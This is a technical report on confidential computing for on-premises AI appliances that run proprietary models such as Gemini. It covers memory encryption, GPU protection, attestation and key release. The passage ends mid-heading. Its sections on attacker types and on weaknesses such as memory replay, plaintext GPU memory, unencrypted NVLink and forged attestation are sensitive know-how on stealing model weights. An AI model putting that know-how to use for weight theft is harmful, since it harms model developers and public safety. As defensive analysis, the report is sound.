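# Confidential computing and model-weight protection in on-premises AI appliances

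## What is an on-premises AI appliance, and who has to be kept out of it?

An on-premises AI appliance is a server that comes with an AI model and the software to run it, and is installed in the customer's own building or in a data centre that the model's developer does not control. Staff and programs send it questions, documents or images over the local network and get answers back, much as they would with a cloud service. The developer of a cloud service holds both the computer and the model, whereas an appliance puts the developer's most valuable file, the model, in a machine that somebody else can unplug, carry away or open. To protect the model, developers rely mainly on confidential computing, a family of hardware features that shield a running program from whoever administers the computer.

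### Why developers usually keep their models to themselves

The appliance must protect the model's weights, which are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that the developer's training run produces. Everything else needed to run a model is fairly standard, so anyone who copies the weights and has suitable machines can run the model without its developer.

Such a copy is not very large. Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* lists eight graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do the model's arithmetic), each with 141 gigabytes of memory, for a server that runs Google's Gemini models. If the weights fit in that memory, as they do in normal use, they take up at most about 1.1 terabytes. Any one of the server's eight 15.36-terabyte drives could hold thirteen copies of that size. Uploading one would take about 25 hours over a 100-megabit-per-second link, the slowest Google permits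 for the server.

Once someone has stolen a copy of the weights, the developer cannot get it back. A court can order the thief to delete the file, but nobody can check how many duplicates exist, and each one works without any contact with the developer. Anyone who has a copy can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Serving the model from the developer's own cloud avoids these problems because customers receive only the model's output. The developer can also watch for misuse, close accounts, and correct or withdraw the model. Companies with proprietary models therefore mostly sell access to them rather than copies.

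### Why some customers want the model in the building

Banks, hospitals and governments often cannot send their data to someone else's cloud, or have decided not to. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* (2025) names two of the laws involved, the American health-privacy law HIPAA and the European Union's data-protection regulation, GDPR. Other countries require data to stay within their borders, and a cloud provider may have no suitable data centre there. A Google Cloud sales manager quoted in Zawya's *Omani firms can adopt AI while keeping data at home* (2026) acknowledged that Gemini was not available in Oman. Omani firms could store their data in Muscat and have Google process it in its cloud, but this helps only where the rules permit processing outside the country.

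The questions that staff type are sensitive too. A bank's prompts can reveal a planned takeover, and a hospital's can identify a patient. Dave Driggers, chief executive of the server-rental company Cirrascale, told the technology news site VentureBeat that customers first worried about handing over their databases and only later realised that every prompt and answer was also private. Speed and pricing can also be reasons to buy an appliance. A factory may want to avoid the delay of sending requests to the cloud, and Dell advertises a flat licence per server instead of a charge for each use.

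Until 2025, the only realistic way for such customers to run a capable language model themselves was to use an open model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Open models trailed the best proprietary ones. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) describes regulated industries as choosing between modern AI tools and full control of their data.

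### Gemini outside Google's cloud

Shirodkar (2025), then head of Google Distributed Cloud, announced on 9 April 2025 that Gemini would run on that product, on NVIDIA machines that customers could buy from Google or through other channels. Google Distributed Cloud is Google's cloud software packaged to run in customers' own buildings. It comes in a connected version, which keeps a link to Google, and an air-gapped version, which has no connection to any outside network. According to TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*, this made Gemini the first proprietary frontier model (one at or near the best available) offered for on-premises use. Anthropic and OpenAI did not then support on-premises use of their latest models. SiliconANGLE reported on 27 August 2025 that the air-gapped version was generally available and the connected version was still in preview.

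Cirrascale, based in San Diego, announced on 22 April 2026 that it was also offering Gemini through Google Distributed Cloud, in both connected and air-gapped form (Cirrascale, 2026). Most public information about the machine comes from Driggers's interview in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). The appliance is a single Google-certified Dell server with eight NVIDIA GPUs. It can be in Cirrascale's data centre or the customer's, and customers don't share machines. Either Cirrascale or the customer owns the hardware; Google does not. Driggers said that Google requires a far larger minimum purchase for private installations built on its own AI chips.

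The appliance went into preview immediately. VentureBeat gave June or July 2026 for general availability, and Network World's *Cirrascale to offer on-prem Google Gemini models* (2026) gave late June or early July. By early December, there seems to have been no public announcement that it had left preview. Cirrascale's product page presents the service as usable now and invites customers to contact an expert, which would be consistent with either preview or general availability.

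### Four claims about the appliance, and the evidence for them

The VentureBeat article contains four claims about how the appliance protects the model and the customer's data:

- Gemini runs under confidential computing, so that even physical possession of the machine does not give access to the weights.
- The model sits only in volatile memory, the kind that loses its contents without power, so switching the machine off removes the model.
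- The caches that hold a user's session clear themselves when the session ends, unless the customer chooses to save the contents.
- If someone interferes with the protected environment, the machine switches off and records a marker of the violation, after which it has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google.

The last three come from Driggers, who sells the product. Cirrascale's press release and product page do not mention volatile memory, session clearing or any response to tampering. Network World reports that the model is held in memory and that the machine turns itself off on intrusion, but it attributes both claims to Cirrascale, so it does not independently confirm them. The interview with Driggers is the only source for the marker and the session clearing.

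The evidence for confidential computing is stronger, because the companies that build the parts vouch for it in writing. It relies on a trusted execution environment, or TEE, a part of a processor's memory and execution that the hardware shields from the operating system and the administrator. A confidential virtual machine runs entirely inside a TEE. Google said at launch that Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud uses Intel's TDX for the central processors and NVIDIA's confidential computing for the GPUs. Dell states that models and data stay encrypted all the way from system memory to GPU memory. NVIDIA says its hardware protects the provider's Gemini models from unauthorised access. All three companies have a commercial interest in these claims, and none of the texts reports a test by an outsider, but the manufacturers have committed to a specific mechanism that outsiders can buy and attack.

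The closest thing to a public specification is *how it works*, Google Cloud's technical page for its own connected product. The page describes a single Dell XE9680 with two Intel processors, two terabytes of main memory and eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, which looks much like Cirrascale's machine. The model runs in confidential virtual machines, which Google checks by remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a report identifying the machine and the software it started, and another party verifies the report. In a typical design, the provider encrypts the weights for delivery and hands over the decryption key only after the report passes, a step called key release.

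The page does not fit easily with Driggers's description on three points. First, six of the drives store data for the confidential virtual machines, which leaves open whether an encrypted copy of the weights is also stored on disk. Second, the machine needs a constant internet connection for attestation. If it loses contact with Google for more than 30 minutes, the confidential virtual machines shut down, but they can restart when contact returns, without the machine being marked or sent back to the factory. Third, Driggers promised the full Gemini, but the only model listed on the page in June 2026 was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is smaller and cheaper than Google's top models.

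These discrepancies do not refute Driggers, since Google's page covers a different product. However, Cirrascale's appliance is hard to match to any documented product. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026), a post by Google's head of the product line from the day of Cirrascale's announcement, describes the air-gapped version as running on hardware that Google supplies and the connected version as running on the customer's own. An air-gapped server that belongs to the customer fits neither description. Cirrascale may supply certified hardware on Google's behalf or sell a configuration that Google has not yet documented, or Driggers may have been simplifying for a reporter. A specifications page from Google would show which explanation is right. For now, the first claim is fairly trustworthy as a description of the design, while the other three are plausible but unconfirmed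 vendor statements.

### Other proprietary models on customers' premises

Google is no longer the only vendor in this market. CIO Dive reported that Dell had expanded its partnerships with Google and Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models for businesses, to speed up on-premises use. Hewlett Packard Enterprise sells an air-gapped version of its large Private Cloud AI system. According to Data Centre Magazine (2026), some of the company's servers were undergoing certification for Fortanix Confidential AI, a product that uses NVIDIA's confidential computing to run models and process sensitive data on site.

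In July 2026, Google extended its offer to Indian companies and public bodies, which can run Gemini inside their own infrastructure without the public internet (The New Indian Express, *Google localises Gemini AI for regulated sectors, expands enterprise push in India*, 2026). Driggers expects other frontier developers to follow.

### Provider, owner, operator, user

An appliance involves four parties, and one organisation may fill more than one role. The model provider, here Google, developed the model and wants its weights kept secret. The hardware owner possesses and administers the machine. The operator keeps it running from day to day. The users type the prompts. A bank that buys a server and has Cirrascale manage the service is both owner and user, and Cirrascale is the operator. If the bank rents a server in Cirrascale's data centre, Cirrascale is both owner and operator.

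Google is concerned first about the machine's owner, and then about anyone the owner lets near it. Its procedures for the connected product reflect this. Customers must buy an exact list of parts, and Google asks for each server's service tag and for identifiers printed on its data drives. Until a Google technician comes to install the software, the customer has complete control of the machine. Following the instructions, the customer starts Linux on it and runs a checking program with full administrator rights. Google then replaces that system with its own. From then on, Google depends on the hardware to keep the customer out, although the customer still powers and cools the machine and holds the keys to it.

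Users have reason to worry about every other party. An administrator might read their prompts out of the machine's memory. NVIDIA says prompts stay encrypted and invisible even to infrastructure operators, according to IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026). The same protection thus guards Google against the owner and users against the operator. It does not protect users from the software inside the machine, which Google wrote and which must handle prompts in readable form. An air gap helps there because it leaves the software with no connection to Google. The connected product has one, and Google's firewall rules for it allow traffic to a "recitation check service" at Google, presumably a check for output that repeats published text. The rules do not specify what the machine sends.

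Cirrascale adds its own management software, which sets priorities among users, gives each role an allowance of tokens (the word fragments used to count text in language models) and spreads requests over several machines. If prompts pass through this software in readable form outside the shielded environment, the operator can read them there, however well the hardware protects the model. It is unclear from Cirrascale's public descriptions whether this happens.

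Owners and operators have their own fears. They cannot inspect the sealed software they run, and a lost connection or a false alarm can stop it working. They also depend on a foreign company whose government might order it to cut them off. Google Cloud Dedicated, a version of Google's cloud that local partners run in Europe, addresses that last fear. According to *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026), the partner can keep the system running for twelve months without any contact with Google and can refuse updates. Google plans to add Gemini to it but had set no date by November 2026. In India, according to TelecomTalk's *Airtel’s Air-Gapped Cloud Lets Organisations Run AI Without Internet Connectivity*, the telecoms company Airtel runs Google's air-gapped cloud for defence and government bodies with its own staff on site. The operator, provider and user there are therefore three separate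 organisations.

Behind all of them stand Dell, Intel and NVIDIA. Everyone who relies on the shield has to trust the companies that built it.

### From a curious administrator to a laboratory

Whether the protection is good enough depends on the attacker, so it helps to distinguish four types by what they can reach and how much effort they can put in.

| Attacker | What they start with | What they can try |
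|---|---|---|
| Curious administrator | Passwords to the server and its remote-management controller | Reading memory, disks and logs with ordinary software tools |
| Bribed insider | The same passwords, time alone with the machine, a paymaster with expertise | Altering software or firmware, plugging in a device prepared by someone else, taking out a drive |
| Thief | The machine or its drives, usually without power or passwords | Reading whatever survives on the drives or in memory |
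| Owner or state with a laboratory | Lawful possession, specialists, spare machines to practise on, no deadline | Opening the case, tapping the wiring between chips, examining the chips themselves, developing new attacks |

On an ordinary server, the curious administrator can read the model weights, because the operating system can read the memory of every program it runs and the administrator controls the operating system. Confidential computing exists to remove that access. A thief who takes the whole machine is in some ways less dangerous than the insider, because moving a server normally means unplugging it. If the weights are only in volatile memory, they are lost soon after the power is cut, so the thief has very little time to recover them.

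Most computer security assumes that the owner of a machine wants it protected. The attacker with a laboratory breaks that assumption. Makers of games consoles and pay-television cards have long had to defend their products against their own customers, and determined customers have often broken those defences. A console maker can survive some piracy, but Google's position is worse in one respect, because a single successful theft at any site exposes the model's weights. A server in a provincial hospital holds the same weights as one in a ministry if both run the same model, so the model's safety depends on the least trustworthy place where it is installed.

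Driggers told VentureBeat that data-sovereignty laws create demand for Cirrascale's appliance in smaller countries where Google has no data centre, and that research institutions with laboratories around the world would want it too. Each such sale puts a copy of the weights under another government's jurisdiction, and that government could order the hardware owner to hand over the machine.

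## How does the hardware keep its owner from reading memory?

Encryption can protect a model on a drive or on its way across a network. To answer a prompt, however, the server has to decrypt the weights and hold them in memory, because the processor needs their actual values to do arithmetic. The administrator of an ordinary server can copy them from memory without breaking the file's encryption. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes this exposure of "data in use" as the gap that confidential computing closes.

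Homomorphic encryption is a mathematical alternative that allows arithmetic on data while it stays encrypted. It is far too slow for language models. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) puts the overhead at up to 10,000 times and reports that even simple image recognition takes minutes. Model providers therefore use hardware that lets the processor work on readable data while blocking everyone else's access to it.

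### A virtual machine closed to its own host

A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, with its own operating system, running on a physical server (the host). A program called the hypervisor creates virtual machines and divides the server's memory and processor time among them. Normally the hypervisor and anyone who administers the host can read everything inside a virtual machine. Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) and AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) prevent this by enforcing access controls inside the processor and encrypting any data that leaves it.

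The processor controls access to memory in pages, which are usually four kilobytes each. An AMD processor keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page and blocks the hypervisor from writing to pages that belong to a confidential virtual machine. A separate security processor on the same chip manages the keys. On an Intel processor, the TDX module, a program signed by Intel, runs in a mode that the hypervisor cannot enter. The hypervisor still sets how much memory a virtual machine gets, but it has to call the module to assign the pages. If the hypervisor tries to read a private page, an Intel processor returns zeros, while AMD processors have traditionally returned ciphertext.

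These checks happen inside the processor, so they can't stop someone from opening the case and tapping the wires to the main memory modules, which plug into slots on the circuit board. The processor's memory controller therefore encrypts private data before sending it to the modules and decrypts it when it returns. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, explain that each confidential virtual machine gets its own temporary key. The key stays in the processor, and neither the hypervisor nor the administrator can retrieve it.

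The owner can still switch the machine off, deny it memory or refuse to start it. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA do not promise to prevent such denial of service.

### Same data, same address, same ciphertext

To encrypt memory, TDX uses AES, the standard cipher for bulk data. AES turns a block of 16 bytes into another block of 16 bytes under a secret key. On its own it would turn every block of zeros in memory into the same ciphertext, and an eavesdropper could see the outline of the data from the repetitions. A mode called AES-XTS prevents this by mixing in the block's address:

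C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

P is the data, C is the ciphertext and E is AES encryption under the secret key. T is a mask that the memory controller computes from the address with a second key. ⊕ is XOR, which gives 1 wherever two strings of bits differ. AMD's memory encryption belongs to the same family and also depends on the address.

A toy version with four-bit blocks and a fixed secret table in place of AES shows the formula's consequences. Suppose a program stores a user's number of remaining login attempts at address A, where the mask is 0110. The mask for address B is 0011.

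| Event | Address | Data (P) | P ⊕ T | After the cipher | Ciphertext (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five attempts left | A | 0101 | 0011 | 1010 | **1100** |
| User mistypes, four left | A | 0100 | 0010 | 0111 | 0001 |
| User logs in, back to five | A | 0101 | 0011 | 1010 | **1100** |
| Program stores a five elsewhere | B | 0101 | 0110 | 0001 | 0010 |

The five at address B looks different from the five at address A, as intended. But a five at address A always gives 1100, because nothing in the formula changes with time. Cryptographers call such encryption deterministic. An eavesdropper on the memory wires who sees 1100, then 0001, then 1100 again knows that the old value has returned, even without knowing what it is. If the eavesdropper can guess what the program was doing at the time, they can build a dictionary of ciphertexts and their likely meanings.

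Deterministic encryption reveals little about the weights. The server writes them once and never changes them, so an attacker has no sequence of values to compare, and the masks hide repetitions between addresses. The risk is greater for data that has few possible values or changes predictably, including the intermediate steps of some cryptographic calculations. An attacker could recover a signing key from that data and then use the key to obtain the weights, as in the bus attacks discussed later in this report.

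### Why servers gave up freshness

Memory protection can provide three properties. Confidentiality keeps data secret, integrity means that the processor detects altered data, and freshness means that a read returns the latest value written to the address.

AES-XTS provides neither. In a replay attack, an attacker who can write to the memory module records 1100 while the user has five attempts left, waits until the count drops to four, and puts 1100 back. The processor decrypts it to a valid five. The attacker can repeat this after every wrong guess without learning a key.

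To prevent an attacker from replaying old memory contents, the processor has to keep a counter for every block of memory, raise it at each write and include it in a cryptographic tag stored with the data. The counters take up too much space to fit on the chip, so they have to be stored in main memory, where an attacker could replay them too. A second layer of counters therefore protects the first, a third protects the second, and so on up to a single counter that the processor keeps on the chip.

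Intel built such a tree for the first version of SGX, an older trusted execution environment that shields single programs rather than virtual machines. Early chips reserved 128 megabytes for SGX, and counters and tags used about a quarter of that. If each counter covers eight below it, 128 megabytes of 64-byte blocks need seven layers. The two terabytes of main memory in Google's documented server would need twelve layers and, at the same rate, about half a terabyte for counters and tags. A single read could trigger up to a dozen others, although a cache would avoid most of them. Intel dropped the tree for server chips to cover all of main memory at nearly full speed.

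Intel states that its AES-XTS encryption gives "limited confidentiality protection", and no integrity or anti-replay protection, against attackers with physical access, and cites its own 2021 paper, which had already described this limit. Fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 models with performance cores have an optional mode that adds cryptographic integrity. The memory controller stores a short tag with the data, and the check fails if someone alters a block or moves it to another address. An old block still passes if its old tag is restored with it, so this mode doesn't prevent replay. SEV-SNP's integrity protection relies on the page-ownership checks described above, which restrict the hypervisor but not someone with physical access to the memory wires.

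Descriptions of the technology often blur this distinction. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that the hardware detects replay of a confidential virtual machine's memory. Intel's statement contradicts this for an owner who has opened the case, and Intel is the better authority on its own chips.

### From the encrypted file to the GPU

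The central processor does only a small part of a language model's arithmetic. The weights have to reach the GPUs, so the protection has to extend to a second kind of chip and to the connections in between. Combining NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* of its reference design with the measurements of Gu and colleagues gives the following path:

1. The provider delivers the weights as an encrypted file. The host can store, copy or delete the file but has no key to it.
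2. The confidential virtual machine starts and passes attestation, and a key-release service sends the model key into it.
3. Software inside the virtual machine decrypts the weights into private memory. The memory controller encrypts them again, under the virtual machine's own key, before they reach the memory modules.
4. The GPU's driver, which also runs inside the virtual machine, encrypts the weights under a key that it shares only with the GPU. It places the result in a staging buffer (or bounce buffer), a part of main memory that the host can read too.
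5. The GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its add-on devices. It checks that nobody has altered the data, decrypts it and stores it in a protected region that takes up most of its own memory.
6. The GPU's arithmetic units read the weights from that region, in plaintext, for every token the model produces.
7. If the model is spread over several GPUs, they exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between its chips.

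The staging buffer is necessary because TDX and SEV-SNP treat every device as untrusted and block them all, including the GPU, from reading private memory. A later technique, trusted I/O, would let an approved GPU read private memory directly over an encrypted link. Blackwell GPUs nominally support it, but Gu and colleagues note that both generations still used staging buffers with version 590 of NVIDIA's driver. Linux gained the first parts of the necessary software in February 2026.

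When the virtual machine starts, the driver and the GPU agree on a secret that nobody listening on the link can work out. On the H100, a Hopper GPU, they derive 44 keys from it, with separate keys for each direction and for different parts of the chip. The cipher is AES again, but in a mode called GCM, which adds protections that memory encryption lacks. Each message carries a tag that reveals tampering. Both ends also count the messages and mix the count into the encryption, so the same data looks different each time and a recorded message fails the check if someone resends it. One counter per channel is enough because a link carries messages in order, whereas memory would need a counter for every block.

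The GPU also has to block the host from accessing the GPU's memory and controls. Gu and colleagues tested this on an H100 by reading the whole 16-megabyte window through which a host normally controls the chip, which took about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a usable value. With it on, only 1,042 locations (0.02%) did, and nearly all the others returned zero. NVIDIA has not published what those 1,042 locations do.

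The researchers also found gaps in the staging buffers. The driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU but leaves much of the addressing around them readable, so a hostile host can follow which commands are in progress and might be able to repeat or drop some of them. The host can also work out the size of large transfers from how long they take. None of this exposed the weights, but the part of NVIDIA's software that moves them is closed, and the researchers could only infer how it protects them. They asked NVIDIA to encrypt the remaining details.

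### Hopper and Blackwell

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing in its Hopper GPUs (including the H100 and H200) and extended it in its Blackwell GPUs (including the B200 and B300). The two generations differ mainly in machines where several GPUs work on one model, as the largest models require.

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU to GPU, over PCIe | Encrypted, through staging buffers | The same; direct encrypted access planned |
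| GPU to GPU, over NVLink | Plaintext | Encrypted |
| GPUs in one confidential virtual machine | One, or all eight in a special mode | Up to eight |
| GPU's own memory | Plaintext | Probably plaintext |

On Hopper, a confidential virtual machine can use all eight GPUs of a server only in a mode called Protected PCIe, which encrypts traffic between the CPU and GPUs but not between the GPUs themselves. Gu and colleagues attribute the lack of encryption between GPUs to speed. Blackwell chips have dedicated circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic between GPUs at close to full speed, according to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum.

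The feature reached customers later than NVIDIA's descriptions suggest. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described encrypted eight-GPU operation on Blackwell, but release notes from the same month still limited each confidential virtual machine on Blackwell to one GPU (NVIDIA, 2025). A user in the forum thread later confirmed that eight B200s worked with full NVLink encryption on driver 590, and Asad and Grunseid have since measured such a machine.

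This affects Gemini because the server that Google documents for its connected product has eight H200s, which are Hopper chips. If Google spreads a model over several of them, the traffic between them is in plaintext. That traffic consists mostly of intermediate results, since each GPU loads its own share of the weights through the encrypted PCIe path, so tapping NVLink would threaten the privacy of prompts and answers more than the weights. With enough recorded traffic, an attacker might be able to calculate parts of the weights, but that is much harder than copying them. The connections run through a dense circuit board at very high speed, so an attacker would need laboratory equipment to tap them but would not have to open a chip.

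In the August 2025 release, Protected PCIe also could not change its encryption keys while the virtual machine was running, which is a drawback for a machine that runs for months. NVIDIA warned that an attacker could collect ciphertext and try to break the key, and advised customers who needed new keys to restart the virtual machine.

### Plaintext in high-bandwidth memory

The weights spend almost all their time in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips inside the GPU package. In its introduction to confidential computing on the H100, a Hopper GPU, NVIDIA states that the GPU runs "plaintext code on plaintext data". NVIDIA says it does not encrypt HBM because it considers memory inside the package safe from everyday physical attack tools.

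Researchers disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts its HBM. Chrapek and colleagues write that the B100, an early Blackwell model, introduced HBM encryption. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) write in *CloakLM* that on both generations the weights are stored in HBM as plaintext, protected only by access control. Neither group tested its claim. Chrapek and colleagues could not get a Blackwell GPU in confidential mode, and Jain and colleagues mention the point as background to a different proposal.

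NVIDIA's documents favour Jain and colleagues but don't settle the question. Nertney and Mandakolathur list NVLink encryption and direct encrypted access over PCIe among Blackwell's additions, but not HBM encryption. They do mention keys that "encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", which could mean encryption of the GPU's memory or only of data on its way in and out. The August 2025 release notes are better evidence. They cover both the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card whose memory chips sit on the circuit board outside the GPU package. NVIDIA states there that the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts traffic between the GPU and its memory, but makes no such statement about the B200. NVIDIA would have good reason to mention memory encryption if it had added it to its flagship, so B200 and B300 GPUs most likely keep the weights in plaintext too. Asad and Grunseid write that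 weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but they measured only speed and assumed the security.

Jain and colleagues argue that encrypting HBM would slow it down too much. This is less convincing than the documents, since CPUs encrypt their main memory with a modest slowdown and the RTX PRO 6000 evidently does the same. But HBM is several times faster than either kind of memory, so the encryption circuits would have to be correspondingly larger. NVIDIA probably decided that the package protected the HBM well enough.

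The hardware keeps most attackers from reading the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An administrator with every password cannot read it, because the GPU blocks access from outside. Someone who opens the case finds no slot or cable to tap, because the memory stacks and the processor share one package, with more than a thousand microscopic connections for each stack. An attacker would have to cut into the package and probe those connections while the chip is running, because the memory loses its contents without power. Gu and colleagues consider this technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

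But an attacker who manages to probe the HBM needs no key, because NVIDIA does not encrypt it. If it were encrypted, the probes would yield only ciphertext, and the attacker would still have to extract a key from inside the processor. NVIDIA does not promise protection against this attack. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "basic physical attacks", such as devices inserted into the PCIe link or the main-memory slots, among the threats that confidential mode protects against, and "sophisticated physical attacks" among those it does not. An attack by a state laboratory that can buy a dozen GPUs to practise on falls into the second category. Each GPU the laboratory destroyed would cost it tens of thousands of dollars, which is little compared with the value of a frontier model.

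Jain and colleagues propose a system called CloakLM that would hinder such an attacker by shuffling the weights around in HBM, so that a raw copy would be jumbled. They present it as a way to make theft harder, not as a guarantee of secrecy. Another option is GPUs that encrypt their memory. According to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, the company validated its reference design on a Dell server with AMD processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 cards. Each card has about 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with 141 for the H200, and the cards communicate over PCIe, so a very large model might not fit, and would run more slowly if it did.

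The generation after Blackwell may not change this. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page describes Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-sized system that joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs into one protected domain. NVIDIA promises to protect the GPUs' memory, but the page's wording could mean access control alone.

### What the protection costs in speed

On current hardware, confidential computing usually reduces a server's output by a few per cent. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, ran the same models with protection on and off on a machine with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200s. The protected runs used TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode. NVIDIA published its own figures in July 2026 for a server with the newer B300.

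| Test | Hardware | Model or task | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, improved software | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, prompts of 1,024 tokens | 2.0–7.5% |
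| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, prompts of 8,192 tokens | 1.0–3.6% |

NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of the unprotected speed. Its table averages about 96%, with a low of 92.5% for 128 simultaneous requests with short prompts. The real loss may be slightly larger, because NVIDIA ran the unprotected comparison without an option that can speed up communication between GPUs. The two benchmarks used different models, chips and loads, so their results can differ without either being wrong. Both companies have an interest in reporting a small slowdown, but they published enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

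Asad and Grunseid also found that the delays come from communication, while the GPU calculates as fast as before. A CPU directs a GPU by submitting many small programs, called kernels, and each submission now has to pass through an encrypted channel. This raised the time per submission from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. In a synthetic test that imitated a language model producing tokens, each step involved about 181 submissions and took 2.4 times as long with protection on. When the researchers recorded the whole step and submitted it as a single package, the slowdown fell to 4%.

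Badly configured software can therefore slow the system considerably. On a single GPU, a widely used serving program lost 35–39% of its speed in its standard form, mainly because protection forced it to wait for each token before preparing the next. Packaged submissions and some patches reduced the loss to below 1%. The slowdown from encrypting NVLink is harder to remove because it grows with the share of time that GPUs spend exchanging data. Training involves a lot of this exchange, which is why its loss is 10–13%.

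Loading the model takes longer too, but only when the machine starts. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second over the encrypted link to one GPU, so filling a B200's 183 gigabytes would take about 18 seconds. Protection also reserved a fixed 700 megabytes of each GPU's memory and did not increase energy use.

These figures are for Blackwell, but Google's documented server uses Hopper chips. On a single H100 running a small model, Chrapek and colleagues measured losses of 4–8%, which shrank as the load grew. An eight-GPU Hopper server loses no performance to NVLink encryption because it does not encrypt NVLink.

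## How does attestation decide whether the model may be unlocked?

A confidential virtual machine shields whatever software runs inside it, including malicious software. The owner of an appliance could start one with a copy of the provider's program altered to write the decrypted weights to a drive. The provider guards against this by releasing the decryption key only if the virtual machine passes attestation.

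NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture, a design for other companies to copy, shows how this works for proprietary models on customers' machines. According to its *Introduction*, the design aims to let the provider keep exclusive control of the weights without ever seeing the customer's prompts or answers.

### From encrypted file to released key

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the sequence:

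1. The provider builds and signs the guest image, which is all the software that will run inside the confidential virtual machine. It also encrypts the weights and writes a policy with the conditions for releasing the key.
2. The provider loads the key and the policy into a key server on the customer's premises.
3. The operator sets up the firmware, switches the GPUs to confidential mode and starts the image.
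4. A checking program, the verifier, sends the virtual machine a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
5. Software in the virtual machine collects signed evidence from the CPU and the GPUs. The evidence includes the nonce.
6. The verifier compares the evidence with the policy and with reference values, the known-good measurements of approved firmware and software.
7. If everything matches, the key server sends the model key into the virtual machine over a secure channel.
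8. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and begins to accept requests.

A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the software changes. Intel's processors can combine the hashes of many components in one register by chaining them:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(component))

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins the two values end to end. Each new value depends on everything loaded before it, so an owner who starts an altered kernel cannot get back to the approved value by loading the correct kernel afterwards.

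Small changes to the machine's setup are enough to block the key that unlocks the model. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* tells installers to try starting the machine with a different disk image, different virtual firmware or a different number of virtual processors, and to confirm each time that no key arrives. They use a harmless test key to check the successful case.

The nonce prevents an attacker from recording a good report and presenting it again later. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes an audit of the system Meta built to run AI features on WhatsApp messages inside trusted execution environments. The version it examined lacked a nonce, so an attacker who compromised a single session could have reused that session's report indefinitely, on a fake server anywhere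 in the world.

### One machine that passes and one that fails

The middle column of this table comes from a sample result that Intel (2026) publishes for a machine with Blackwell GPUs. The right-hand column is a made-up variation in which the operator has left older firmware on the GPUs and NVIDIA has since revoked that version because of a flaw.

| Check on each GPU | Current firmware | Outdated firmware |
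|---|---|---|
| Certificate for the GPU's signing key | Valid | Valid |
| Signature on the report | Valid | Valid |
| Nonce | Matches | Matches |
| Debugging access | Disabled | Disabled |
| Firmware measurements | Match NVIDIA's values for version 97.00.D9.00.35 | Match NVIDIA's values for the older version |
| Certificate for those values | Good | **Revoked** |
| Overall result | True | False |
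| Model key | Released, if the CPU also passes | Withheld |

The failing machine's GPUs are genuine and correctly report firmware that NVIDIA wrote, but an attacker may know how to break into that firmware. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users in this position to switch to a version that NVIDIA has not revoked. The operator can then restart the machine and try again with a new nonce. A provider can also set a stricter policy and refuse versions that NVIDIA still accepts.

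### Back to the keys in the silicon

Anyone can generate a key and sign a false report with it, so the verifier needs to know that the signing key belongs to a real chip. The manufacturer burns a secret into each chip's fuses at the factory, and the chip's signing key depends on that secret. The manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key. AMD, for example, uses its root key to certify an intermediate key, and the intermediate key to certify each chip's key. The verifier checks each signature from the report up to AMD's root key, which it already has.

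AMD also derives the chip's signing key partly from the firmware version. An update gives the chip a new key and a new certificate, and a chip with old firmware cannot compute the newer key. The verifier should therefore take the version from the certificate rather than the report, where compromised firmware could put a false number. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's verifier relied on the number in the report.

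In Intel's sample, the certificates for the GPUs' own keys expire in the year 9999. In practice only revocation can end their validity, so it is important that the verifier learns of any revocation.

The chain gives no protection if an attacker can make a genuine chip attest to a false state. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged attestation reports on Intel TDX with a small device on the memory bus. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a firmware flaw that allowed forgery on AMD servers.

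### Why the CPU and GPU have to pass together

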